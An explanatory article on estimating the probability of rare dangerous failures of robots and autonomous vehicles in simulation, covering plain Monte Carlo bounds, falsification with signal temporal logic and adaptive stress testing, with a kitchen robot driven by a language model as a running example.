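# Estimating the Probability of Rare Catastrophic Robot Failures in Simulation

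## What is being estimated, and why plain testing cannot measure it

Rare-failure estimation means estimating how often a machine will fail dangerously when such failures are too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Developers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars built many of its methods. They work mostly in simulation, because simulated crashes hurt nobody and a computer can run millions of simulations. Makers of robots that use a language model to carry out plain-language instructions now face the same problem.

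Self-driving cars and household robots are embodied agents, which are AI systems that sense and act in the physical world through a vehicle or robot. In *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, He, Jia and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why the safety of these systems is hard to assure. The number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the surroundings, and dangerous events are so rare that most of the data collected carry little information about them.

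### How a language model drives a robot

Engineers connect a language model to a robot in two common ways. In one design, the model is a planner. It takes in the request and the camera images, picks a skill, checks the outcome and picks the next skill. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching an object from a drawer. The planner calls an opening skill, checks whether the drawer has opened, and then either reaches inside or tries the opening again. Each skill can be a hand-written motion routine or a learned controller.

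The other design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a text instruction and outputs robot motions. Developers usually start with a model trained on pictures and text, then train it further on recordings of robots moving.

Current products combine the two. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLA that controls a full humanoid and a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that talks to people, plans tasks lasting several minutes and directs the VLA. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that developers declare the VLA, or a navigation program, as a tool the planner can call. It also reports that the planner halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. An earlier Google DeepMind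 page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, cautions that this kind of feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), tells users not to use the model for work where a malfunction could foreseeably kill or injure someone.

Some systems combine a VLA with a general-purpose model. In one set of simulated trials in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), a VLA supplied 85.6% of the control steps, and GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, generated or corrected the other 14.4%. Others use no VLA. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose every motion target and measured 22.48% success over 2,100 simulated trials, higher than all 40 trained robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard. A month later, in *Fewer Tokens,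 Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) reached 51.6% on the same benchmark by having the model write short programs that call simple motion and perception routines.

Those percentages measure how often robots finish jobs, not how safely they do them. A robot may complete every order while swinging a hot pan past a child's head, and one that drops half the bowls it tries to stack may never hurt anyone. Robots at the present level of skill do cause harm. When Zhang and colleagues moved from simulation to real hardware, unsafe actions damaged their equipment.

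### The quantities involved

Take a kitchen robot that accepts spoken instructions. A planner interprets the request and a vision-language-action model (VLA) moves the arms. Failure means injuring a person, and the developer's target is at most one injury per million tasks.

A rollout is one simulated or real run of the agent, here a single task from the spoken request until the arms come to rest. The system under test is the complete agent (speech recognition, planner, VLA and motor controllers). Testers usually treat it as a black box, meaning they choose the conditions and record the behaviour without reasoning about the internals. Neural networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for techniques that prove properties of a network from its weights, so black-box testing is the practical option (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box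 Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

X denotes everything that varies from one rollout to the next: the layout of the kitchen, where people stand and how they move, the wording of the request, noise in the cameras, and the random draws a language model makes when it generates text. The operating distribution, P0, is the probability distribution of X that the tester assumes the robot will meet in use. Somebody has to construct it from expert judgement or data. For cars, the data can be very good. Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, extracted 403,581 lane changes from a study of ordinary driving around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and fitted distributions to the gaps and closing speeds. A kitchen-robot developer would need a comparable record of kitchens, people and requests.

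A safety score f(x) assigns each rollout x a number, with lower values meaning less safe. The rollout counts as a failure when f(x) is at or below a threshold γ. For collisions, the usual score is the miss distance, the closest that two objects came to each other. Corso and colleagues give an aviation example, in which a near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft are simultaneously less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. For the kitchen robot, the score could be the smallest gap between a person and anything hot, sharp or fast that the robot is moving, with contacts given negative scores that are lower for greater force. That score would miss the fire a robot could start by heating a metal bowl in a microwave oven, a danger that He and colleagues mention. The failure count is meaningful only if the tester includes every kind of injury in the score.

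The failure probability is then

p = P0( f(X) ≤ γ ),

the chance that a rollout drawn from the operating distribution ends in failure. It depends on P0 as much as on the robot, and the same machine has a different p in a home with toddlers. The target for the kitchen robot is p = 10⁻⁶ per task. That may sound strict. But a fleet of 10,000 robots doing twenty tasks a day each would, at exactly that rate, injure someone about every five days. He and colleagues cite 10⁻⁹ per flight hour as the corresponding threshold for aircraft.

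### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a robot is "safe" may want the answer to any of these:

- Does any failure exist? Falsification searches for a single x with f(x) ≤ γ.
- Which failure is likeliest? Among all x with f(x) ≤ γ, this is the one with the highest density under P0.
- How probable is failure? The answer is p itself.
- Can a tester certify an upper bound? This means showing, with a stated confidence, that p lies below a limit fixed in advance.

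Corso et al. define finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating p as separate tasks, each with its own algorithms. He et al. argue that certifying a bound on p should be the condition for deploying such systems at scale.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose a search discovers that the kitchen robot hands over a knife blade first when the speaker mumbles and a dog crosses the room. This shows that the robot can fail, but p could still be 10⁻³ or 10⁻¹². Zhao and colleagues object to testing cars on worst-case scenarios for this reason. Such tests expose a weakness without considering how often the scenario occurs, so they may not compare two designs fairly. Similarly, the most likely failure might be a child reaching for the counter while the robot carries a pan, yet most injuries might come from ten thousand odder situations, each less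 likely by itself. Even an estimate of p may not be enough to certify the robot. If the best guess is 3 × 10⁻⁷ but the uncertainty extends to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the developer has not shown that the robot meets its target.

Formal verification has a stronger goal, which is to prove that no failure exists under any conditions. Corso et al. leave it out of their survey, and He et al. judge it impractical for machines such as household robots because the models are too complex and the surroundings too varied. Another reason they give is that methods that cover every case tend to label many harmless situations unsafe.

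### What counting failures costs

The obvious way to estimate p is plain Monte Carlo: draw n independent rollouts from P0, count the k that fail, and report k/n. Each rollout contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it has variance p(1 − p), and the average of n of them has variance p(1 − p)/n. The relative error is the standard error divided by the quantity itself:

√( p(1 − p)/n ) / p = √( (1 − p)/(pn) ).

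Setting this equal to a desired relative error ε and solving for n gives

n = (1 − p)/(pε²) ≈ 1/(pε²) when p is small.

Zhao and colleagues derive the same expression for a confidence interval, except that n is multiplied by the square of the normal quantile for the chosen confidence level (1.96 for 95%). Without that factor, the expected number of failures in the test is np, or about 1/ε², whatever the value of p. Relative precision therefore depends on the number of failures observed, and rarer failures take more rollouts to observe. To estimate the kitchen robot's injury rate to within a relative error of 10%, a tester needs about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, that takes about 100 million tasks and, on real robots, would injure about 100 people.

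A cheaper test gives up on measuring p and tries only to bound it. If the true failure probability is p, then n rollouts in a row pass without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs a clean run so long that a robot with rate p would manage it at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. For the kitchen robot, the exact figure is 2,995,731 tasks, or about 3 million.

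Robots that meet the target will often fail this test. A robot whose true injury rate is a third of the target has only a 37% chance of completing 3 million tasks without an injury. At a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. If one injury occurs, the required total rises to about 4.7 million tasks.

Robot benchmarks are far smaller than this. Zhang and colleagues ran 2,100 trials, which is a large evaluation for the field. If the robot had done nothing dangerous in any of them, the result would support an upper bound of about 1.4 × 10⁻³ on the probability of a dangerous failure, roughly 1,400 times the kitchen robot's target.

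Both formulas also assume that rollouts are independent draws from the same distribution. Robot researchers commonly make this assumption, and *Memory Without Curation* (2026) states it explicitly, noting that it is not strictly true of results pooled across different tasks. The assumption could fail badly for the kitchen robot. If the robot performs three million tasks in ten kitchens, the test samples three million requests but only ten kitchens. If the danger comes from a feature of the kitchen, such as a glass door that the cameras cannot detect, the effective sample size is closer to ten.

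### The case of self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the American policy institute RAND, applies these calculations to cars. Its benchmark is the 2013 record of American drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It calculates how far a self-driving fleet would have to travel to support three kinds of claim with 95% confidence, and how long that would take 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

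| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles to show the fleet is no worse, if nothing fails | Miles to know the fleet's rate to within 20% | Miles to show the fleet is 20% better (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths: 1.09 | 275 million (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 11 billion (500 years) |
| Reported injuries: 77 | 3.9 million (2 months) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) |
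| Reported crashes: 190 | 1.6 million (1 month) | 51 million (2.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The entries for deaths follow from the formulas above. Three divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ is 275 million miles. For 20% precision the fleet must record (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Smaller improvements over human drivers take more miles to detect, and a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock call even these figures optimistic because they are based on a known, constant human rate, when that rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety through test driving alone and need other methods alongside it, including simulation.

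A December 2025 post to a system-safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its accident-free miles. It argues that every vehicle is built with many precautions, so the realistic question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The objection is fair, and Bayesian arithmetic shows how much prior confidence can shorten the test. With a uniform prior on p, meaning no view beforehand, the kitchen robot still needs about 3 million clean tasks to reach a 95% probability that it meets its target. A prior equivalent to 2 million clean tasks (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 2 million) cuts the test to 1 million. But a developer who holds that prior is already 86% sure, before the test begins, that the robot meets the target, and has to justify that confidence from design and analysis. The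 post also grants that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### The bill for the kitchen robot

At three minutes a task, 3 million tasks take 150,000 robot-hours, which 100 robots working around the clock would finish in about two months. The clean-run test is therefore physically possible, as it is for car injuries but not for car deaths. It would still need realistic people and requests in every kitchen, and those people would be at risk if the robot turned out to be less safe than hoped. A new version of the VLA or the planner could behave differently, so the old run would not show that the new version is safe. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take the same 100 robots nearly six years.

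Testing in simulation injures nobody, but the language model calls cost money. Si and colleagues put their price at $0.94 to $0.96 per simulated rollout on short kitchen tasks such as closing a toaster-oven door, at September 2026 list prices, and at $2.20 on a harder two-armed benchmark with depth cameras. At $0.95 per rollout, 3 million failure-free rollouts cost about $2.9 million, and the 100 million needed for 10% precision cost $95 million, excluding the computers that run the simulator. A large company could afford the smaller sum occasionally, but could hardly do so for every software update. With plain sampling, a target as strict as aviation's 10⁻⁹, applied per task, would multiply both costs by a thousand. Methods that steer the simulation towards dangerous scenarios aim to reduce the number of rollouts, but any probability they produce is still subject to the simulator's errors.

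## Falsification: searching for any failure

Falsification addresses the first of the four questions, whether any failure exists. The tester writes a requirement precisely enough for a computer to check, and a program searches for a rollout that breaks it. This takes far fewer rollouts than counting failures, but it does not produce an estimate of p. The field's annual competition allows 1,500 simulations per search, which would cost about $1,400 at the kitchen robot's price per rollout.

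### From a requirement to a number

Engineers usually write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its building blocks are comparisons such as d > 0.5, where d could be the distance in metres between a robot's arm and the nearest person. "And", "or" and "not" combine the comparisons, and temporal operators fix when they must hold. "Always" demands a condition throughout an interval, "eventually" demands it at some moment in the interval, and "until" demands one condition up to the moment another becomes true. For a 60-second task, "always stay more than 0.5 m from a person" becomes

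□[0,60] (d > 0.5),

where the box means "always". With a diamond for "eventually" and v for the arm's speed in metres per second, a tester can also demand a reaction:

□[0,60] (d < 0.5 → ◇[0,0.2] (v < 0.01)).

Whenever a person comes within half a metre, the arm must slow almost to a standstill within 0.2 seconds.

A true-or-false verdict would give a search little to go on, because nearly every rollout passes. Testers therefore compute robustness, a number that measures how far a rollout was from breaking the requirement. It is negative when the rollout violates the requirement. Corso and colleagues trace the definition to work by Fainekos and Pappas and by Donzé and Maler. The calculation runs from the inside of the formula outwards:

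- The comparison d > 0.5 has robustness d − 0.5 at each moment.
- "Not" flips the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

Suppose the distance must always be at least 0.5 m, and the simulator records distances of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m. The margins are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Because "always" means the requirement must hold at every step, the rollout's robustness is the smallest margin, 0.1. If the last distance had been 0.4 m, the robustness would have been −0.1. Robustness is negative when the requirement is violated, so it can serve as the safety score f(x), with the threshold γ at zero.

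Robustness can be misleading when a requirement combines quantities with different units. Suppose the requirement also limits the robot's grip force to 40 newtons, and a typical rollout has margins of 0.3 m and 15 newtons. "And" takes the smaller number, so the robustness is 0.3, and it stays at 0.3 if the force climbs from 25 to 39 newtons. The search therefore has no information that the grip force is close to its limit. Rescaling the signals helps, but only if the tester knows their ranges in advance.

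### The search loop

The tester first turns the scenario into a list of numbers with allowed ranges. For the kitchen robot these might be the position of a pan, the brightness of the room, and a person's walking speed at five moments, with the simulator filling in the speeds between. The program then repeats four steps:

1. An optimiser picks a value for every number on the list.
2. The simulator runs that scenario and records what happened.
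3. A monitor computes the robustness of the recording.
4. If the robustness is negative, the program reports the scenario as a counterexample. Otherwise the optimiser uses the scores so far to choose another scenario, until the budget runs out.

Optimisers differ mainly in how they use the earlier scores. Simulated annealing keeps one current scenario and proposes random changes to it. It accepts any change that lowers the robustness, and accepts a change that raises it by Δ with probability exp(−βΔ), where β is a setting that usually grows during the search. A change that raises the robustness by 0.1 is accepted 37% of the time at β = 10, and less than 1% of the time at β = 50. Accepting some of these changes early helps the search leave a scenario that is less safe than its neighbours but still not a failure. The method needs only a score from the simulator, but it builds no model of the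 earlier results, so it may need many rollouts.

Bayesian optimisation builds a model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of untried scenarios and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The optimiser uses both to choose the next rollout. The method suits slow simulators and agents that behave differently each time. According to Corso and colleagues, Gaussian processes scale badly with the number of inputs and rollouts.

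Reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose each disturbance, such as where the person steps next, based on the simulation so far. Because the policy doesn't have to specify a whole scenario in advance, it works better for long tasks, where the number of possible scenarios grows exponentially with time. But it can need many simulations, and Corso and colleagues warn that the training procedures are sometimes brittle.

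A generative model can also propose the scenarios. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, Peltomäki and Porres (2025) train two neural networks during the search. One predicts robustness from the inputs, and the other learns to turn random noise into inputs for which the first predicts a violation. The program simulates one of the proposed inputs, adds its true robustness to the data and trains both networks afresh. On competition benchmarks, the method performed about as well as the best existing tools. It assumes that the system under test is deterministic, so it does not apply to a robot whose language model picks its words at random unless the tester fixes the random draws.

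### What the tools take in and return

S-TaLiRo is a toolbox for MATLAB, a programming environment common in engineering. The user supplies a model, the allowed starting conditions, limits on the input signals, and a requirement in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. The tool returns a violating trace if it finds one, and otherwise the least robust trace it found. *S-TaLiRo* (Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues) demonstrates the tool on a model of a building with ten rooms and four heaters. Each room starts at between 17 and 18 degrees and must never fall below a minimum of between 13 and 14.5. The search covered 14 numbers, of which ten were starting temperatures and four described an input signal. It found a trace with robustness −0.429, in which temperatures fell below the limits by less than half a degree. *PSY-TaLiRo* (Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) presents a Python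 version that lets users swap in their own monitors and optimisers.

Breach, another MATLAB toolbox, takes similar inputs and returns input signals that cause a violation. Its graphical interface lets the user set the parameter ranges and inspect the resulting trajectories. Corso and colleagues describe S-TaLiRo and Breach as the field's benchmark standards.

VerifAI, from the University of California, Berkeley, is designed for systems with learned components, such as a neural network that reads camera images. The user supplies a simulatable model of the system, a model of its surroundings, and a property to check, which can be a temporal-logic formula, an objective function or monitoring code (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, *VERIFAI*, 2019). The model of the surroundings is usually a program in Scenic, a language for describing scenes with random elements. A line of Scenic might place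 a parked car at a random distance between 5 and 8 metres behind another one. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) extends the tool to Scenic programs that also describe how the other cars or people behave over time.

VerifAI searches over features such as positions and colours, and the simulator renders them as pixels. It returns violating traces and an error table with a row for each counterexample and a column for each feature, so the user can look for features the failures share. In one test, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search could move and turn the objects, recolour the broken-down vehicle, and change the car's speed and reaction time. The search showed that the neural network missed the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed.

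### The 2026 competition

Since 2017 researchers have compared these tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for software that tests or verifies control systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools. The test problems include an automatic transmission, five cars following one another, a pacemaker and an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. Each tool ran ten searches per requirement. For three of the requirements, the table shows how many of the ten searches found a violation and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful searches.

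| Requirement | Uniform random sampling | PSY-TaLiRo (Bayesian optimisation) | CRLFal (reinforcement learning) | ForeSee (tree search) | GLLMPro (GPT-5 proposes inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: speed stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 5 (1,132) | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) |
| Transmission: if the engine stays under 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, speed stays below 65 for the first 20 | 10 (327) | 9 (472) | 10 (35) | 10 (149) | 8 (239) |
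| Five cars: a rule about the gaps between them | 10 (37) | 10 (32) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) |

The last column, GLLMPro, is new this year. It gives GPT-5 the requirement, a description of the inputs and the robustness of earlier tests, and asks for up to eight new scenarios at a time. On the speed limit, GPT-5's first simulated proposal broke the requirement in every search. Breaking it takes heavy throttle and no braking, which was probably easy to guess because the prompt kept the signals' original names. On the five cars, GPT-5 found no violation in three of ten searches, while random sampling found one in every search.

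In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) reported that robustness-guided search finds violations more consistently than uniform sampling. The first row of the table fits that claim, but in the third row several guided searches did no better than random sampling. Khandait and colleagues did not name a winner. The teams ran their own experiments, and some tuned their tools to each requirement. PSY-TaLiRo was also at a disadvantage because its team spread one budget of 1,500 simulations over all the requirements of a model. None of the benchmark systems has to interpret camera images or spoken requests, so the scores are weak evidence of how the tools would perform on a kitchen robot.

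### What a result proves

One counterexample proves that the simulated system can fail. Anyone with the simulator can verify it by running the same inputs again, as the competition's organisers have done since 2021. Some reported violations failed this check. One tool, FalCAuN, samples signals only at intervals, so it sometimes reported violations that the full recording did not contain. Even a confirmed counterexample may describe an accident that no machine could have avoided. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, point out that other drivers can cause crashes whatever a self-driving car does.

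A search that finds no failure proves very little. Peltomäki and Porres call falsification sound but not complete, meaning that the violations it finds are real but it can miss others. Waga (2020), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking*, lists the lack of information from a failed search among the method's big problems. The speed limit in the table shows how misleading a clean result can be. GPT-5 found a violation with one simulation, while random sampling found none in 15,000 simulations over ten searches, and two purpose-built tools, ARIsTEO and ATheNA, found none in any of their searches.

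Random sampling probably missed it because several inputs have to be extreme in the same run. The throttle and brake could change every five seconds, so each has four values in the first 20 seconds. If all eight values had to lie in the most extreme fifth of their ranges, about one random draw in 390,000 would succeed.

The 3/p rule for clean runs requires rollouts drawn from P0, so a search that runs 1,500 rollouts without a failure does not show that p is below 0.002. The optimiser picks each scenario based on earlier scores, from ranges that carry no information about how common each value is. Suppose a search on the kitchen robot uses 1,400 of its 1,500 rollouts on people who lunge at the arm, because those scenes have the lowest robustness, and only 100 on ordinary scenes. A robot that burned someone in one of every 500 ordinary tasks would have an 82% chance of completing all 100 without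 burning anyone, although its injury rate would be about 2,000 times the target.

Uniform random sampling can bound the fraction of the input space that produces violations, but not the probability of a violation in real driving. The 15,000 clean simulations of the transmission suggest that violations fill less than about 0.02% of the space of throttle and brake patterns. The probability of a violation depends on how often drivers produce the patterns that cause one. Drivers might routinely floor the throttle for 20 seconds on a racetrack but almost never do so on the way to school.

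Khandait and colleagues also report results from Part-X, a method in PSY-TaLiRo that computes 95% confidence bounds on the share of the input space that fails. For one requirement on the five cars, both bounds were zero, although nine of the ten searches had found violations. A bound of zero therefore does not mean the input space contains no failures.

VerifAI can estimate p only when the Scenic program describes P0 and the tool samples from it without using earlier scores. This is plain Monte Carlo, so the fraction of failures estimates p. If the tool uses scores to guide the sampling, the fraction no longer does. Dreossi and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pole on a cart, using its training reward to guide the search, and recorded 38 failures in 1,000 iterations. The controller's failure probability can't be read off as 3.8%, because the search favoured low rewards and the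 ranges for the pole's mass and length were chosen to probe the controller, not fitted to a population of real carts.

Testers who have no P0 sometimes measure coverage instead, meaning how thoroughly the tests fill the space of scenarios. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, dispersion, which is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test. A small dispersion rules out large untested regions, but it does not show how often the robot will meet the scenarios in the remaining gaps.

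### Debugging without likelihoods

Falsification has a good record of finding bugs. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga, 2021) lists industrial case studies in which engineers used Breach on automotive systems and S-TaLiRo on an engine model. Another group used S-TaLiRo to look for violations in artificial pancreas controllers, which automate insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes. Falsification doesn't require a P0, which is an advantage for a new product such as the kitchen robot.

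Engineers can also use the counterexamples directly to repair the system. An engineer who learns that orange vehicles hide traffic cones can add such scenes to the training images without first finding out how common they are. VerifAI automates this by adding misclassified images to the training set, and Dreossi and colleagues report that this improves the model.

O'Kelly and colleagues object that falsification "does not maintain a link to the likelihood" of the events it finds, which they consider key to deciding what to fix first. This matters most when developers don't have time to fix every failure they find. Suppose a search finds forty ways for the kitchen robot to hurt someone, and the engineers can fix five before release. They can rank the failures by robustness, which measures how badly each one breaks the requirement. But an optimiser that minimises robustness also tends to move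 towards extreme scenes, so the worst failures may involve people moving in ways they rarely do. Fixing the five worst could therefore leave p almost unchanged.

The alternative that O'Kelly and colleagues propose needs a model of P0, and they admit that learning one is a "highly nontrivial statistical task". Plain falsification is therefore a sensible start for a new robot with many frequent bugs and no usage data. As the common failures are fixed, the likelihood of each remaining failure matters more in choosing what to fix next. Even a rough P0 lets a search favour failures that are likely as well as dangerous, which is the idea behind adaptive stress testing.

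## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing searches for the failure that is most likely under the operating distribution, which steers it away from crashes that only very improbable behaviour by others could cause. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was then developing.

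### Failure as a sequence of disturbances

The tester divides a rollout into short time steps. At step t the simulated world is in a state sₜ, and a disturbance xₜ occurs, such as a gust of wind, a pedestrian's change of pace or an error in a camera reading. The operating distribution gives each disturbance a probability density p(xₜ | sₜ), which can depend on the state. The system under test reacts, and the world moves to the next state. If the disturbances are independent from step to step, the density of the whole sequence is the product of the separate densities. The problem is then to choose x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on to

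maximise ∏ₜ p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the last state being a failure.

For the kitchen robot, a disturbance might be the next half-second of a person's movement plus the camera noise. A three-minute task has 360 such steps. With only ten options at each step, there would be 10³⁶⁰ sequences, too many for any program to try.

Lee and colleagues treat the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, picks an action and receives a reward. Here the agent controls the surroundings, and its actions are the disturbances. Reinforcement learning finds actions that earn a high total reward. The agent acts as an adversary, but it loses reward for choosing improbable disturbances.

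The search program needs three functions from the simulator:

- Initialise resets the simulation to its starting scene.
- Step applies one disturbance, lets the system under test react, and returns the disturbance's likelihood, the miss distance and whether a failure has occurred.
- IsTerminal reports whether the rollout has ended, either in failure or at the time limit.

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program, and the testers could not read its internal memory. Lee and colleagues therefore had the agent choose a seed for the simulator's random-number generator at each step. A seed fixes the random draw, so the same seeds reproduce the same flight, and the search can return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. AdaStress, an open-source package from NASA, works with simulators whether or not the search can set their random variables directly.

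### The reward

The reward has three terms:

- At every step before the end, the agent receives log p(xₜ | sₜ), the log-likelihood of the disturbance it chose.
- If the rollout ends in failure, it receives a fixed bonus, R.
- If the rollout ends without a failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance.

Taking logarithms turns the product of the probabilities into a sum, and reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards. For example, three disturbances with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.01, and their natural logarithms sum to −4.6, the logarithm of 0.01. The miss distance helps early in the search, when every rollout is harmless, because it distinguishes the rollouts that came close to failure from the rest.

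The gap between the bonus R and the miss penalty has to be large. Suppose the most likely failure has a total log-likelihood of −60, while an uneventful rollout has a log-likelihood of −5 and misses by 2 metres. With R = 0, the failure scores −60, below the uneventful rollout's −7. Raising R to 100 lifts the failure's score to 40. Once the agent has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one, because a worse injury doesn't raise the score.

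### Tree search and the aircraft study

Lee and colleagues solved the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seed sequences it has tried. At each point in the tree, the program picks the seed with the highest value of

Q + c √(log N / n),

where Q is the average total reward that followed that seed, N is the number of visits to this point, and n is the number of times the program chose that seed here. The second term favours seeds with few trials, and the constant c sets how strongly. When the program reaches a new point, it finishes the rollout with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

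There are so many possible seeds that the program might never try one twice. It therefore limits the number of seeds at each point to kNᵅ, where N is the number of visits to that point. With the study's settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a point with 100 visits has about 25 seeds.

ACAS X warns pilots of nearby aircraft and instructs them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. In the study, the simulated pilots obeyed perfectly, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The search controlled the rest of their flying, using a statistical model fitted to radar records of American air traffic. The sensors had no noise. A near mid-air collision counted as a failure.

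The team ran tree search on 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 rollouts each, and found near-collisions in 18. In the other 82, a near-collision may have been impossible from the starting positions, or the search may have missed it. Plain Monte Carlo, given the same computing time on two-aircraft encounters, found none. With three aircraft and 1,000 rollouts per encounter, tree search found near-collisions in 25 of 100.

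Several near-collisions came from bad timing. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, and they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, which came from coordinating aircraft only in pairs.

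Other failures occurred only when pilots suddenly dived or climbed towards a passing aircraft. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive earlier traffic alerts that the simulator did not include. The credibility of a "most likely" failure therefore depends on how accurate the model's probabilities are.

Tree search can also test software that takes a complete plan at once. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied it to a commercial program that turns a list of waypoints into a flight path. They added waypoints one at a time but ran the program only on the finished list. The search found more failures than plain Monte Carlo or a standard importance-sampling method, and the failures it found were more likely.

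### Neural networks and the pedestrian crossing

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the disturbances. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared this with tree search in simulations of a car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. Both methods controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. The network received the pedestrians' relative positions and speeds and produced the mean and spread of a distribution, from which the program drew the next disturbance.

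The table shows how many simulator steps each method used and the reward of the collision it found. A reward closer to zero is better.

| Scene | Steps, tree search (as reported) | Steps, average single tree search | Steps, neural network | Reward, tree search | Reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
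| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians, on opposite sides | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Koren and colleagues' claim that the network needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did holds in the first and third scenes but not in the second, where it needed 43%. For this comparison, they multiplied tree search's average number of steps by 100, to represent the number needed for confidence in the result. Without that factor, the network used 6 and 16 times fewer steps than tree search in the first and third scenes and 43 times more in the second. It found better-scoring collisions in all three.

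However, a less likely collision can receive a higher reward, because the study replaced the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M). Here M is the Mahalanobis distance, a measure of how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average. Suppose a collision requires disturbances that add up to ten standard deviations. Ten disturbances of one standard deviation reduce the reward by 6.9 in total, while a single disturbance of ten reduces it by only 2.4. The single disturbance therefore receives the higher reward, even though it is more than 10¹⁹ times less likely under the normal distribution that the study assumed.

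Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, used M itself, which scores the two cases equally. Their main change was to use a network with memory, which takes as input only the starting scene and its own previous action. One trained network can therefore cover a continuous range of starting positions and speeds, whereas the earlier design required a new network for each starting condition.

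In the first and third scenes the pedestrians were to blame for the collisions, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. The second exposed a fault in the car, which ignored people until they had stepped off the kerb. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reduced the number of collisions where the car was blameless by changing what counts as failure. They used a formal set of driving rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, and counted a collision only if the car had broken the rules for more than a set share of the rollout. Under the ordinary reward, the car was blameless in the most common type of collision. After the change, it had broken the rules in every collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the rollout. They also added a bonus for collisions whose paths differ from those already found,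 because the ordinary search kept returning similar ones.

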